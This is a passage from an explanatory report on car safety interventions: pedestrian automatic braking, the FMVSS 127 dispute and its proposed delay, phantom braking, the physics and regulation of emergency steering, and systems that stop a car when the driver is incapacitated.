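The evidence that automatic emergency braking (AEB) protects pedestrians is weaker. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Cicchino, 2022) found that cars with pedestrian AEB hit pedestrians 27% less often. But it found no reduction on dark roads without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. PARTS found only a 9% reduction, in a category of crashes that also includes cyclists.

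Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has been least useful to pedestrians in the dark, when about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require AEB that detects pedestrians at night. IIHS (2024) welcomed the inclusion of this requirement in the federal safety standard FMVSS 127.

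NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. In 2024, 39,254 people died in American motor vehicle crashes, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Saving 360 lives would reduce that number by less than 1%, presumably because most new cars already have some form of AEB, which the standard would only improve. The standard still looks like good value, since NHTSA put its cost at $354 million a year and its net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, as Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports.

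### Why carmakers oppose the American standard

Carmakers adopted automatic emergency braking before the law required it. In 2016, twenty of them promised to fit it to nearly all their new American vehicles by 2022. By the end of 2023, according to Boursorama, they had fitted it to at least 95% of them.

But in June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, petitioned NHTSA to relax the new standard. Several manufacturers also petitioned. They wanted the tests to allow contact at speeds up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven.

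The second change would have made the test much easier to pass. If a car avoids the obstacle in 90% of runs, and each run is independent, it has a 48% chance of succeeding in all seven runs but a 97% chance of succeeding in at least five. NHTSA refused both requests.

Much of the argument was about whether any car could meet the standard. None of the vehicles in NHTSA's 2020 research passed all the tests. In its 2023 research, one car avoided hitting the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, but not in every run of the hardest condition. The Alliance said that one car passing some of the time did not show that the whole fleet could comply.

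NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the average new car and that its makers had not designed it for the new standard. The law also allows the agency to set standards that force manufacturers to develop better technology. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, 10% of model year 2023 vehicles avoided a stationary vehicle in every run, compared with 56% of model year 2024 vehicles. This is a large improvement, although 70 km/h is well below 100 km/h.

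The Alliance had a better argument about timing. When NHTSA tested three vehicles at speeds of 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 4.2 metres in that time. If it starts braking 0.15 seconds after the last moment at which it could stop in time, it hits a stationary obstacle at about 29 km/h, assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s².

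The variation at 100 km/h may be different, but a manufacturer whose cars must pass every run has to allow for the slowest one, so in most runs the car will brake earlier than it needs to. NHTSA answered that manufacturers can control how much their own cars vary, and that the standard does not dictate when the brakes come on. This is true, but a rule that forbids contact in effect sets a latest moment for braking.

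On 17 January 2025 the Alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. The Alliance called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* called the lawsuit profoundly disappointing. In February 2025 the court put the case on hold so that the new administration could review the standard, according to the National Law Review. The case was still pending in November 2026.

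### Braking for nothing

Carmakers also say the standard will cause more needless braking, according to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024). This is plausible, because a car must decide earlier whether to brake if it is to avoid a crash from 100 km/h.

Even a very accurate system can produce more false activations than correct ones, because emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has one emergency in ten years but passes 100 things a day that the system could mistake for one, such as parked cars, signs and bridges. That makes 365,000 chances for error over ten years. If the system is wrong about only one in 100,000 of them, it will brake needlessly three or four times for each real emergency.

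The two false-activation tests in FMVSS 127 can't measure an error this rare. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. A system that brakes too early may pass both tests and still annoy or endanger drivers elsewhere, but if it brakes too late, the car fails the collision tests and the manufacturer cannot sell it. The standard therefore gives manufacturers a stronger reason to avoid missed activations than false ones.

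Defect investigations offer some protection against this, since NHTSA can seek a recall when a system brakes dangerously. In 2024 it widened an inquiry into nearly 3 million Honda cars after drivers complained of sudden braking with nothing ahead. But investigations begin after people have bought the cars and can take years.

NHTSA opened one such investigation in May 2023, into certain Freightliner lorries, after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle. In some cases the lorry came to a complete stop in its lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. Eighteen complaints are enough to show that the fault may be dangerous, but not how common it is, because many drivers never complain and the count does not take into account how far the lorries had travelled.

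Lorry drivers are the most worried about false activations. A fully loaded American lorry can weigh 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes), and hard braking on a slippery road can make the trailer swing round. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how Carrie Moore was driving on a snowy road in Michigan when her emergency brakes came on for no reason, and her lorry jackknifed and nearly hit the central reservation. Other drivers told regulators that shadows from bridges, or guardrails on a bend, had set off the brakes.

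The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association opposed a 2023 NHTSA proposal that would require manufacturers to fit AEB to heavy lorries and require the system to stay on whenever the lorry is in use. The association's executive vice president, Lewie Pugh, told Congress in 2024 that a technology that works well on cars may not work on lorries, because their loads vary so much. A tanker full of moving liquid, for example, has to stop differently from a trailer full of paper towels.

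These reports come from people who were already opposed to the rule, and nobody has compared them with the number of crashes that AEB prevented. Europe's experience since 2015 shows that a country can require AEB on lorries without halting freight, but not that false activations are rare or that a system suits every American lorry. The US Department of Transportation planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*.

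### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet FMVSS 127. The deadline would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones.

The two-year extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment once the notice appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Many people took the proposal for a final decision, understandably, because the agency headed its announcement *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. FenderBender, a trade magazine for repair shops, reported that NHTSA had extended the deadline, while CollisionWeek correctly called it a proposal.

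In 2024 NHTSA cited rapid progress in automatic braking as evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to NHTSA, preliminary tests show that model year 2025 cars have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates, so it is hard to judge how far these cars fall short.

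Land Line quotes a more practical worry from the notice, that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. A delay would prevent that, but it would also postpone requirements that cars can already meet. If cars have difficulty only at high speeds and in poor light, NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for slower daylight tests and postpone only the rest.

Safety groups objected on the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, called the delay unnecessary. It pointed out that the 2024 rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply, until 2029, and that, by NHTSA's count, 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The National Consumers League (2026) also condemned the proposal. In 2024 IIHS had thought the original deadline was already later than necessary.

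The 90% figure does not show whether carmakers need more time, because a car can have AEB and still fail the new tests. It is also hard to calculate how many lives a two-year delay would lose. At 360 lives a year, the total would be about 720, but this is an upper limit. Carmakers are likely to improve their systems during the delay anyway, and the standard would save 360 lives a year only once cars that meet it had replaced older ones.

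A delay would not satisfy the carmakers. John Bozzella, who leads the Alliance, welcomed the proposal but said that cars with AEB will behave erratically and confuse their drivers unless NHTSA changes the standard substantially. NHTSA has asked for evidence on this, including data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

### Do the objections reject the principle or the performance demanded?

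The carmakers object to the tests and the deadline, and the truck drivers object to systems that brake for shadows, but none of these critics argues that a car should let an inattentive driver crash. A system that stopped reliably and never braked without cause would resolve nearly all their objections, so in this sense AEB has near-consensus support.

The carmakers came closest to an objection of principle when they asked NHTSA to allow a manual control for turning AEB off, as UN Regulation 152 does. The agency refused. A driver might want such a control because the system keeps making mistakes, which is a complaint about performance, or because they think the decision should be theirs however well the system works.

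Requiring cars to avoid collisions at high speed can raise the question of whether a car should overrule its driver, because it must start braking earlier. If a car at 50 km/h is 0.9 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, its driver has probably not seen the danger. At 100 km/h, with 1.7 seconds left, some drivers will have seen it and be about to steer past, so braking would overrule their decision. More accurate sensors would not solve this, because the uncertainty is about what the driver intends to do.

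One solution is to let the car brake too late to prevent a high-speed crash but early enough to make it less severe. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h waits until 1.2 seconds before impact and then brakes at 8 m/s². An attentive driver has about half a second longer to steer around the obstacle than if the car braked early enough to stop, but an inattentive driver hits it at 56 km/h. A crash at that speed has less than a third of the energy of one at 100 km/h, though it can still kill. People who agree that cars should brake for inattentive drivers could still disagree about whether the extra half second justifies allowing that crash.

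## Should a car steer around an obstacle by itself?

An attentive driver at 100 km/h can sometimes steer past a stopped car when it is too late to brake. On a road with lane markings, the international rules let a car steer itself back into its own lane, but not across a marking to get round an obstacle. Regulators have been much more cautious than the public discussion, in which people often name steering around an obstacle the driver has not seen, alongside automatic braking, as an obvious case for intervention.

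Transport Canada's *Automatic emergency steering* describes two designs. Some systems add to the driver's steering when it is not enough to avoid a crash. Others steer even if the driver has not moved the wheel. The first design is like brake assist, because the driver has already decided to swerve and the car only helps. The difficulties arise with the second, because the car decides whether to swerve and in which direction.

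### The last moment to steer

Suppose a stopped car is in the middle of the lane, and the car approaching it has to move 2 metres sideways to get past, slightly more than its own width. With a constant sideways acceleration *a*, moving a distance *y* takes

*t* = √(2*y* / *a*)

A sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² is a hard swerve. At that rate the car needs √(4 / 5), or about 0.9 seconds, to move aside. This time does not depend on the car's speed, whereas the time needed to stop rises in proportion to speed. The table compares how far from the obstacle each manoeuvre has to begin, with braking at 8 m/s².

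| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer past |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 7.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 12.4 m |
| 70 km/h | 23.6 m | 17.4 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 24.8 m |
| 130 km/h | 81.5 m | 32.3 m |

The distance needed to stop and the distance needed to steer past an obstacle are equal at about 51 km/h. Below that speed, a car that can still steer past the obstacle can also stop, so automatic steering adds little. At 100 km/h, the car can still steer past the obstacle for about 23 metres after it is too late to stop. It covers that distance in 0.8 seconds, which is a long time for a system checking whether the danger is real.

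To miss a pedestrian who has taken one step off the kerb, a car may have to move only 0.75 metres sideways, which takes 0.55 seconds. From about 32 km/h upwards, the car can then still steer clear when it is too late to stop by braking, so steering could help in town as well. But a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h also covers about 0.75 metres in that time. The car gains nothing by steering in the direction the pedestrian is walking, so the system has to predict where the pedestrian is going. Tolksdorf, Smit and van der Ploeg (2026) combine such predictions with a risk assessment in their work on emergency steering for pedestrians.

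### What the calculation leaves out

Tyres take time to reach their full sideways force after the wheels turn. If the force builds up evenly over 0.3 seconds, the 2-metre sideways movement takes 1.04 seconds instead of 0.9. Brakes have a similar delay, so this makes little difference to the comparison between steering and braking.

Straightening up makes a much bigger difference. After 0.9 seconds the car has moved 2 metres sideways, but it is still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. Losing that sideways speed at the same rate takes another 0.9 seconds and another 2 metres. The car ends up 4 metres to the side of where it started, which is more than the width of a 3.5-metre lane.

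If the car has only 2 metres of room to the side, it has to start straightening up halfway across. The movement then takes 1.3 seconds, and the car can wait longer to steer than to brake only above about 73 km/h. The usual claim that cars should steer rather than brake above 50 km/h therefore depends on having plenty of empty road beside the obstacle.

Rain seems to strengthen the case for steering. If the road offers half as much grip, the time needed to stop doubles, but the time needed to steer rises by only about 40%, because it varies with the inverse square root of grip. At 100 km/h, the last moment to brake is then 3.5 seconds before impact and the last moment to steer is 1.3 seconds before. This assumes that the car estimates grip correctly. If it overestimates grip, braking still slows it down in roughly a straight line, but a swerve may end in a skid.

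The tyres also share their grip between braking and steering. Forces at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so if the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the swerve uses 5, about 6 remains for braking. A car can therefore brake and swerve at once, but if it is already braking as hard as it can, it must brake less hard before it can turn sharply.

Braking is also the better choice if the manoeuvre fails. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is 25 metres from the obstacle, the last point at which it could steer past. If it brakes there, it hits the obstacle at about 70 km/h, with roughly half its original energy. A car that swerves slightly too late without braking hits it at almost 100 km/h.

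### How does the car know that the next lane is free?

The system has to establish that something is in the way before it brakes, but to swerve it must also establish that nothing is in, or about to enter, the space beside the obstacle. Cameras can find the lane markings and the edge of the road. Radar at the rear corners can detect vehicles coming up in the next lane, which forward-facing sensors cannot pick up.

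The rules for ordinary automated lane changes show how much empty road this can take. In these systems the driver switches on the indicator and the car then changes lanes. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), the international rule on steering equipment, gives a formula for the smallest acceptable gap to a vehicle approaching from behind. If the car is travelling at *v* and the other vehicle at a higher speed *u*, both in metres per second, the gap in metres is

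0.4(*u* − *v*) + (*u* − *v*)² / 6 + *v*

The formula assumes that the other driver keeps going at the same speed for 0.4 seconds and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s². The last term leaves a gap equal to the distance the car covers in one second. With the car at 100 km/h and the other vehicle at 130 km/h, the required distance is 43 metres.

If the car has already slowed to 60 km/h for the obstacle, the gap has to be 87 metres. The regulation requires these systems to detect vehicles only up to 55 metres behind, and it generally prohibits cars with that range from changing lanes below about 85 km/h. A system that brakes first and steers only if braking fails could therefore need to detect vehicles much further back than it did before braking.

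An emergency system could accept a smaller gap, because making another driver brake hard is better than hitting a stopped car. If the swerving car stays at 100 km/h and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², a gap of about 13 metres is enough. But other drivers would get less warning. In an ordinary lane change, the car must indicate for at least three seconds before it moves, whereas an emergency swerve is over before most drivers could react.

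### Why a mistaken swerve is worse than mistaken braking

If a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, it stays in its own lane, where other drivers expect it to be. The person most at risk is the driver behind, who should have left enough room to stop. If the car swerves instead, it may hit a cyclist, a pedestrian on the pavement or an oncoming vehicle. These people were in no danger until the car swerved, and they could not have protected themselves by keeping their distance.

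As with braking, needless swerves could outnumber justified ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system swerves 100 times in real emergencies and 300 times needlessly. In 2% of these swerves, it wrongly classifies the space beside the car as empty and hits someone. It prevents up to 98 crashes but hits eight people who had not been at risk, six of them during needless swerves.

The system still does far more good than harm overall, and someone who cares only about the total might accept it. But the eight victims did not buy or drive the car, and they would have been safe if it had braked without swerving. A designer can reduce the number of such victims by letting the car swerve only when its sensors show with near certainty that the space is free, and having it brake otherwise. The system would then miss many chances to steer clear, but most people would probably accept that.

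### What the rules allow

The international and European rules treat three manoeuvres differently: steering within the lane, steering back into it and steering into another lane.

The 2018 version of the United Nations regulation allows manufacturers to fit an "emergency steering function" but does not require it. The car may steer only when it detects a risk of colliding with a vehicle in the next lane or an obstacle ahead. It must not leave the road or hit another road user. It must warn the driver by the time it starts to steer, and the driver must be able to cancel the manoeuvre with moderate force on the wheel.

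On a marked road, the system may not steer the car across a lane marking. The only exception is that it may steer the car back if the car is already leaving its lane, either because the driver has begun to change lanes or has let it drift. If there is no marking on one side, the system may move the car up to 0.75 metres in that direction, and only once.

The 2018 rules prohibit a car from steering itself into another lane to avoid an obstacle, even if that lane is empty, as it might be on a motorway. A car 1.8 metres wide, driving in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres of free space on each side. That is enough to avoid a cyclist near the edge of the lane or a pedestrian who has just stepped into it. To get past a stopped car in the middle of the lane, it would have to move about 2 metres sideways, which the rules don't allow.

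The 2018 text also had no uniform test for the requirement not to hit anyone else. Until regulators agreed on one, manufacturers had to supply documents and evidence and discuss them with the technical service, the body that checks the vehicle before approval. When the car industry proposed rules for emergency steering in 2016, the UN's experts had supported the idea but noted that there were no objective tests of whether it worked safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal of provisions for an Emergency Steering Function (ESF)*, a page on a regulation-tracking website.

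The European Union has separate rules for emergency lane keeping, which corrects a car that is drifting out of its lane whether or not there is an obstacle. The law requires this system in new cars and vans. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, sets out the details.

| Manoeuvre | Emergency steering (UN, 2018) | Emergency lane keeping (EU, 2021) |
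|---|---|---|
| Around an obstacle, within the lane | allowed | not covered |
| Back into the lane | allowed if there is a risk of collision | required if the driver drifts over a solid line |
| Around an obstacle, across a lane marking | prohibited | not covered |
| On a road without markings | allowed, up to 0.75 m | not required |

### Steering back into the lane

The European system has two parts, a warning and a steering correction. The correction has to work at speeds from 70 to 130 km/h on a straight, dry road with a solid line in good condition. It must keep the tyre from going more than 0.3 metres past the inner edge of the line. If the car drifts over a dashed line, the system only has to warn the driver.

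The European Commission's reason for this difference is that drivers are allowed to cross dashed lines, and current technology has difficulty telling whether they mean to. If the car kept correcting drivers who were changing lanes on purpose, they might switch the system off and lose its protection. The type of line is therefore a rough guide to what the driver wants, since few people cross a solid line deliberately.

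It is only a rough guide, though. A driver on a country road may cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. At speeds up to 100 km/h, the system has to correct sideways drifts of 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, so if the driver eases out at 0.4 m/s, it could push the car back towards the cyclist.

The system can distinguish an unintended drift from a deliberate manoeuvre by how the driver is handling the steering wheel. In the official test, the car drifts towards the line with no force on the wheel, whereas a driver passing a cyclist is turning it. The rules require manufacturers to minimise interventions during intended manoeuvres and to explain how the system recognises such manoeuvres. Recognising them matters even more when a driver swerves to miss a pedestrian, the case in which the Andersons' learned rule produced a tie. A hard swerve reaches a sideways speed of over 4 m/s, about nine times the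 fastest drift in the test, so the system should not easily confuse the two.

The driver can switch the system off in the same way as AEB under UN Regulation 152. A driver who needs three corrections in three minutes may well be falling asleep. If the car corrects its course twice within three minutes and the driver does not steer, it must sound an alarm, and each later alarm must last at least ten seconds longer than the one before.

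Other countries are adopting the same approach. The UN turned the European rules into an international regulation, UN Regulation 178, which came into force on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Each country can still decide whether to make the system compulsory. The Australian Government's consultation draft *Australian Design Rule 107/00* (2025) would require it in new models from November 2027 and in all new cars and vans a year later.

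The proposed UN text, included in the Australian draft, says in its introduction that road conditions should not trigger false steering interventions that discourage drivers from using the system. Preventing false interventions will be harder if regulators extend the rules to roads without lane markings, as Australia proposed at a UN meeting in January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany's representative said at the meeting that Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, was planning similar requirements. Many country roads have no markings, so the extension could help where drifting is especially dangerous, but the car would have to detect the edge of the road by recognising grass, gravel or a kerb.

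### When the wheel turns in the driver's hands

An automatic swerve also has to work while the driver is holding the wheel. Automatic braking moves the driver's body forward, but their hands and feet need not resist it, whereas automatic steering turns the wheel in their hands. A driver who has not seen the obstacle may mistake the movement for a gust of wind or a burst tyre and hold the wheel straight or turn it back.

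This reaction could ruin a justified swerve. If a car at 100 km/h begins a 2-metre swerve at the last possible moment and the driver cancels it halfway through, after 0.45 seconds, the car will have moved only half a metre sideways, because most of the movement comes in the second half. It will be 12 metres from the obstacle and, even if it then brakes at 8 m/s², will hit it at about 86 km/h, compared with about 70 km/h if it had braked from the start.

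Making the wheel harder to turn would keep a startled driver from interrupting the swerve, but it would also keep an alert driver from correcting a mistaken one. An earlier warning might help, since a driver who knows what is happening may let the wheel turn. But it would use up some of the time that makes steering attractive, and it would sometimes be a false alarm.

The driver's resistance helps if the swerve is unjustified, but as with emergency braking, it may come too late. A 0.75-metre movement, including straightening up, takes less than 0.8 seconds. Unlike the driver's power to cancel, the limit on distance protects people even if the driver never reacts, because a car that swerves for no reason but stays in its lane will usually hit nothing.

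Researchers have to measure, rather than calculate, how many drivers would grip the wheel and how many would steer back too far and lose control. This means surprising people with swerves in a simulator or on a test track, including some swerves that have no good reason. A study that told drivers what to expect, or included only justified swerves, would make the system look better than it is.

Crash records are also harder to interpret for steering than for braking. A car that can steer around obstacles is likely to have AEB as well, so a lower crash rate may be due to the brakes. And a study that counted only collisions with the vehicle ahead, like those that support AEB, could show a benefit from emergency steering while leaving out any collisions it caused with oncoming traffic.

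### Do people want cars to swerve?

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues asked 1,638 people across two experiments what a car should do when it might hit someone whichever way it goes. Unlike most studies of such dilemmas, which treat the outcomes as certain, these experiments told participants the probability of a collision for each option, though in some versions one of the probabilities was unknown.

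*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) describes the first experiment and reports that its analysis included 872 people. Participants read about a pedestrian in the road in front of either an automated car or a car with a human driver. If the car stays in its lane and brakes, it has a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it swerves, it will miss the pedestrian but has either a 50% or an unknown chance of hitting a bystander on the pavement.

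More people chose to swerve as the risk to the pedestrian rose. When the pedestrian and the bystander each faced a 50% risk, more people chose to stay in the lane than to swerve, though they would have been evenly divided if they had cared only about the chance of a death. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, about 70% chose to stay, according to Mobility Lab, a transport research group. Kahl reports that when the pedestrian had an 80% chance of being hit, people still preferred staying for an automated car but not for a human driver.

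The preference for staying in the lane can lead to more deaths. With an 80% risk to the pedestrian if the car stays and a 50% risk to the bystander if it swerves, staying causes 30 more deaths in every 100 such cases. When the bystander's risk is unknown, someone who wanted only to minimise deaths would choose to stay only if they thought that risk was above 80%. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected harm.

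Participants may have had a good practical reason for their choices that was not included in the experiment's numbers. Kahl repeats an engineer's remark, quoted in the original paper, that a car can sense what is directly ahead more reliably, and control braking more precisely, than it can manage a swerve. Participants who shared this view may have doubted that a swerve was certain to miss the pedestrian.

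In the second experiment, participants learned that the car had hit someone before judging its action. Knowing the outcome affected their opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying in the lane. A manufacturer might take this as a reason to avoid swerves, although a decision based on reasonable information does not become wrong because it turned out badly.

These results fit the rules fairly well, but the participants judged either an automated car or a human driver, not a car that takes over steering from its driver. They also chose between a pedestrian and a bystander, so their answers do not show that people would object to a swerve into a clearly empty lane. Still, if people are more willing to let a human swerve than an automated car, they might prefer a car that helps with the driver's swerve to one that starts its own.

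Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that designers should program automated vehicles not to swerve off course. Lawlor rejects the trolley problem as a starting point, although discussions of automated cars often begin with it. In that problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will hit one.

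One argument for such a rule is that it makes the car predictable to other people. Somebody on the pavement can reasonably expect to be safe from a car whose brakes are working, and a driver in the next lane can expect the car beside them to stay in its lane. The objection is that the person in front of the car may be just as blameless, and might die because the car followed the rule, even though swerving would have put others at very little risk. This objection is strongest when the space beside the car is almost certainly empty, because the rule is then unlikely to protect anyone.

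### Which automatic swerves have near-consensus?

Regulators have been united on what cars may do. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN's 2018 rules on emergency steering passed by 34 votes to none. Its *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2025) lists a vote of 37 to none, with no abstentions, for the later regulation on emergency lane keeping. But the 2018 rules also limit emergency steering, so the vote for them doesn't show that those countries would support a car that swerves into another lane.

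Nearly all regulators therefore accept a car steering itself back into its lane after the driver drifts out unintentionally, provided the driver can cancel the correction. They also accept, but don't require, steering around an obstacle without leaving the lane. This is probably because the car keeps to its own lane in both cases, so even a mistaken intervention is unlikely to harm anyone else.

Swerving into another lane is harder to classify. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, with a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead and an empty lane alongside. Braking cannot prevent the crash, but steering probably can. There seems to be no moral reason for the car to stay in its lane, and the driver has not seen the lorry, so the car would not be overruling a decision. However, there is no agreed way to test whether the car can reliably detect that the lane is empty. If someone might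 be in that lane, better sensors can reduce the uncertainty, but people will still disagree about how much risk the car may transfer to that person to save its own driver.

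## Should a car take over from a driver who is asleep, ill or drunk?

A driver who has overlooked a stopped lorry needs the car's help for only a second or two, but one who has had a stroke needs it until the car has stopped and an ambulance has arrived. People often discuss drunk driving together with this kind of emergency because the driver is unfit to drive in both. But a drunk driver is awake, wants to drive, and will probably object if the car prevents it, whereas an unconscious driver is making no choice.

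### How a car stops for an unresponsive driver

MLIT's *ドライバー異常時対応システム（減速停止型）基本設計書* (2020), a design guideline from Japan's transport ministry, describes a system that stops the car when the driver suddenly falls ill. The system starts when a driver who feels faint presses a button, when a passenger presses one, or when the car detects the problem. Manufacturers have sold coaches with such buttons in Japan since July 2018, according to MLIT's *ドライバー異常時対応システムについて* (2019).

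Automatic detection uses signs that the driver has stopped driving. MLIT's *ドライバー異常時対応システムについて* (2018) lists three: the driver slumps into one of seven postures, such as face down or leaning sideways; the driver's eyes stay closed for at least two seconds; or the driver stops steering. An alert driver on a straight road may hardly move the wheel, so a car that relies on the third sign must also prompt the driver to respond.

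The car then warns the driver with a light and a sound, a vibration or a slight slowing. Under the 2020 guideline, it normally waits at least 3.2 seconds before braking so that a healthy driver has time to react and press a cancel switch. It doesn't have to wait if the driver pressed the button to stop the car, because a mistake is then unlikely.

The braking is much gentler than in AEB, so that drivers behind have time to react. The limit is 4 m/s² for passenger cars with fewer than ten seats and 2.45 m/s² for other vehicles. The hazard lights flash, the horn or a similar alarm sounds, and the car may steer to stay in its lane. At 100 km/h, a car with these settings needs about 12 seconds and 241 metres to stop after the driver's eyes close:

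- 2 seconds to detect the closed eyes (56 metres)
- 3.2 seconds to wait for a response (89 metres)
- 6.9 seconds to brake (96 metres)

While it brakes, the system ignores the accelerator, because a driver who slumps forward may press it. This differs from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which the driver can cancel by pressing the pedal to the floor. The driver can still brake harder than the system does, and the manufacturer may let the driver steer if the car can detect that the steering is deliberate.

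After stopping, the car stays where it is until someone presses the cancel switch or the driver shows that they can drive again. MLIT recommends linking the system to an emergency call service. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry group, has specified a radio message that alerts nearby vehicles to the stopping car.

### What the UN and Euro NCAP ask for

The UN calls such a system a "risk mitigation function". GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* defines it as an emergency function that steers for a limited time to bring the vehicle to a safe stop when the driver becomes unresponsive. In 2021, regulators added it to UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment. Carmakers had pointed out that systems approved earlier might not qualify under the newer rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021).

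The change allows these systems but does not require them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* records seven votes in favour, none against and 27 abstentions. This is weaker evidence of agreement than the vote on emergency steering, which passed by 34 votes to none.

Regulators are still working out the details of how a car should take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) reports that in November 2025 France proposed requiring manufacturers to provide an objective way to determine when the takeover function starts. Without one, a testing body cannot easily check whether the warnings came at the right time. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help a supervising driver to control the car. GlobalAutoRegs lists draft changes from March 2026 to how these systems respond when the driver is unavailable.

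Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but they give carmakers a commercial reason to fit the technology. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) classifies drivers by how long their eyes stay closed. One to two seconds is a microsleep, and three seconds or more is sleep. A driver may count as unresponsive if their eyes have been closed for six seconds, or if they do not look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning.

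The car must begin to take over within five seconds of the start of a distinct warning. It must then keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead while slowing to a safe stop or to below 10 km/h. Meeting these requirements earns 2 of the 30 points for driver engagement, so a car could score well without doing so.

### Where should the car stop?

The simplest systems stop the car in whatever lane it is in. MLIT acknowledges that this may break traffic law and may not prevent a crash. Drivers behind might not realise in time that the car is going to stop completely.

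*Experimental Study of Emergency Driving Stop System (Type of Deceleration and Stop)* (Kojima, Hatano and Tamura, 2020) examined this danger in a driving simulator. People followed a car on a highway until an emergency system stopped it in its lane. In simulator research from 2014 that MLIT cites, a longer warning did not make the drivers behind less likely to hit the car. When the warning went on for too long, some slowed down and then sped up again.

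A more advanced system pulls over. On a Japanese motorway, it keeps the car to 50 km/h or less, changes lanes gradually, slows to 10 km/h as it approaches the shoulder, and stops there. It stops in its lane if it cannot pull over or if 180 seconds have passed, which is 2.5 kilometres of travel at 50 km/h. The version for ordinary roads also avoids stopping in junctions, according to MLIT's *一般道において路肩等に自動で退避するドライバー異常時対応システムのガイドラインを策定しました！* (2019).

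When the driver is asleep, ill or drunk, the car can find a gap in the next lane more easily than before an automatic swerve, because it may have minutes instead of less than a second and can indicate first.

It is hard to tell how many crashes these systems prevent. MLIT counts 200 to 300 crashes a year in Japan caused by a driver's incapacity, but that count doesn't measure the systems' effect. If 5% of vehicles had the system, to use an invented figure, those vehicles would have 10 to 15 of these crashes a year without it. Even if the system prevented half of them, researchers could easily mistake the difference for chance. For now, the case for stopping the car rests mainly on the obvious danger of letting it continue with nobody in control.

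### Why driver autonomy is a weak objection here

An unconscious driver has made no decision for the car to overrule. Hardly any drivers who fall asleep at the wheel planned to keep driving while asleep, so stopping the car hardly ever interferes with their plans, which is what matters on Hooker and Kim's account. Most drivers would surely have agreed beforehand to being stopped. MLIT permits a main switch that turns the system off until the next start, so drivers who object can use it if their car has one.

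The objection is stronger if the car misjudges the driver's state. A driver squinting into low sun may look asleep on camera but has decided to keep going. The warning and the wait protect this driver, because anyone able to make decisions about the car can usually also press a switch.

Some drivers are only partly able to drive. A driver who is falling asleep might wake at the alarm, cancel it and doze off again. MLIT wants the cancel switch to be easy for a healthy driver to use but hard for an ill one, which is difficult with one switch. Whether the car may refuse to return control to such a driver depends on whether the driver or the car should have priority when they conflict.

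MLIT designed its guideline for sudden illness, not for drink or tiredness, which drivers can foresee. But the guideline does not exclude those cases, because a car cannot easily detect whether the driver could have foreseen the collapse. A drunk driver who passes out therefore gets the same help as a driver who has a stroke. The dispute is over whether a car should take over from a drunk driver who is still awake.

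### The American law on drunk driving

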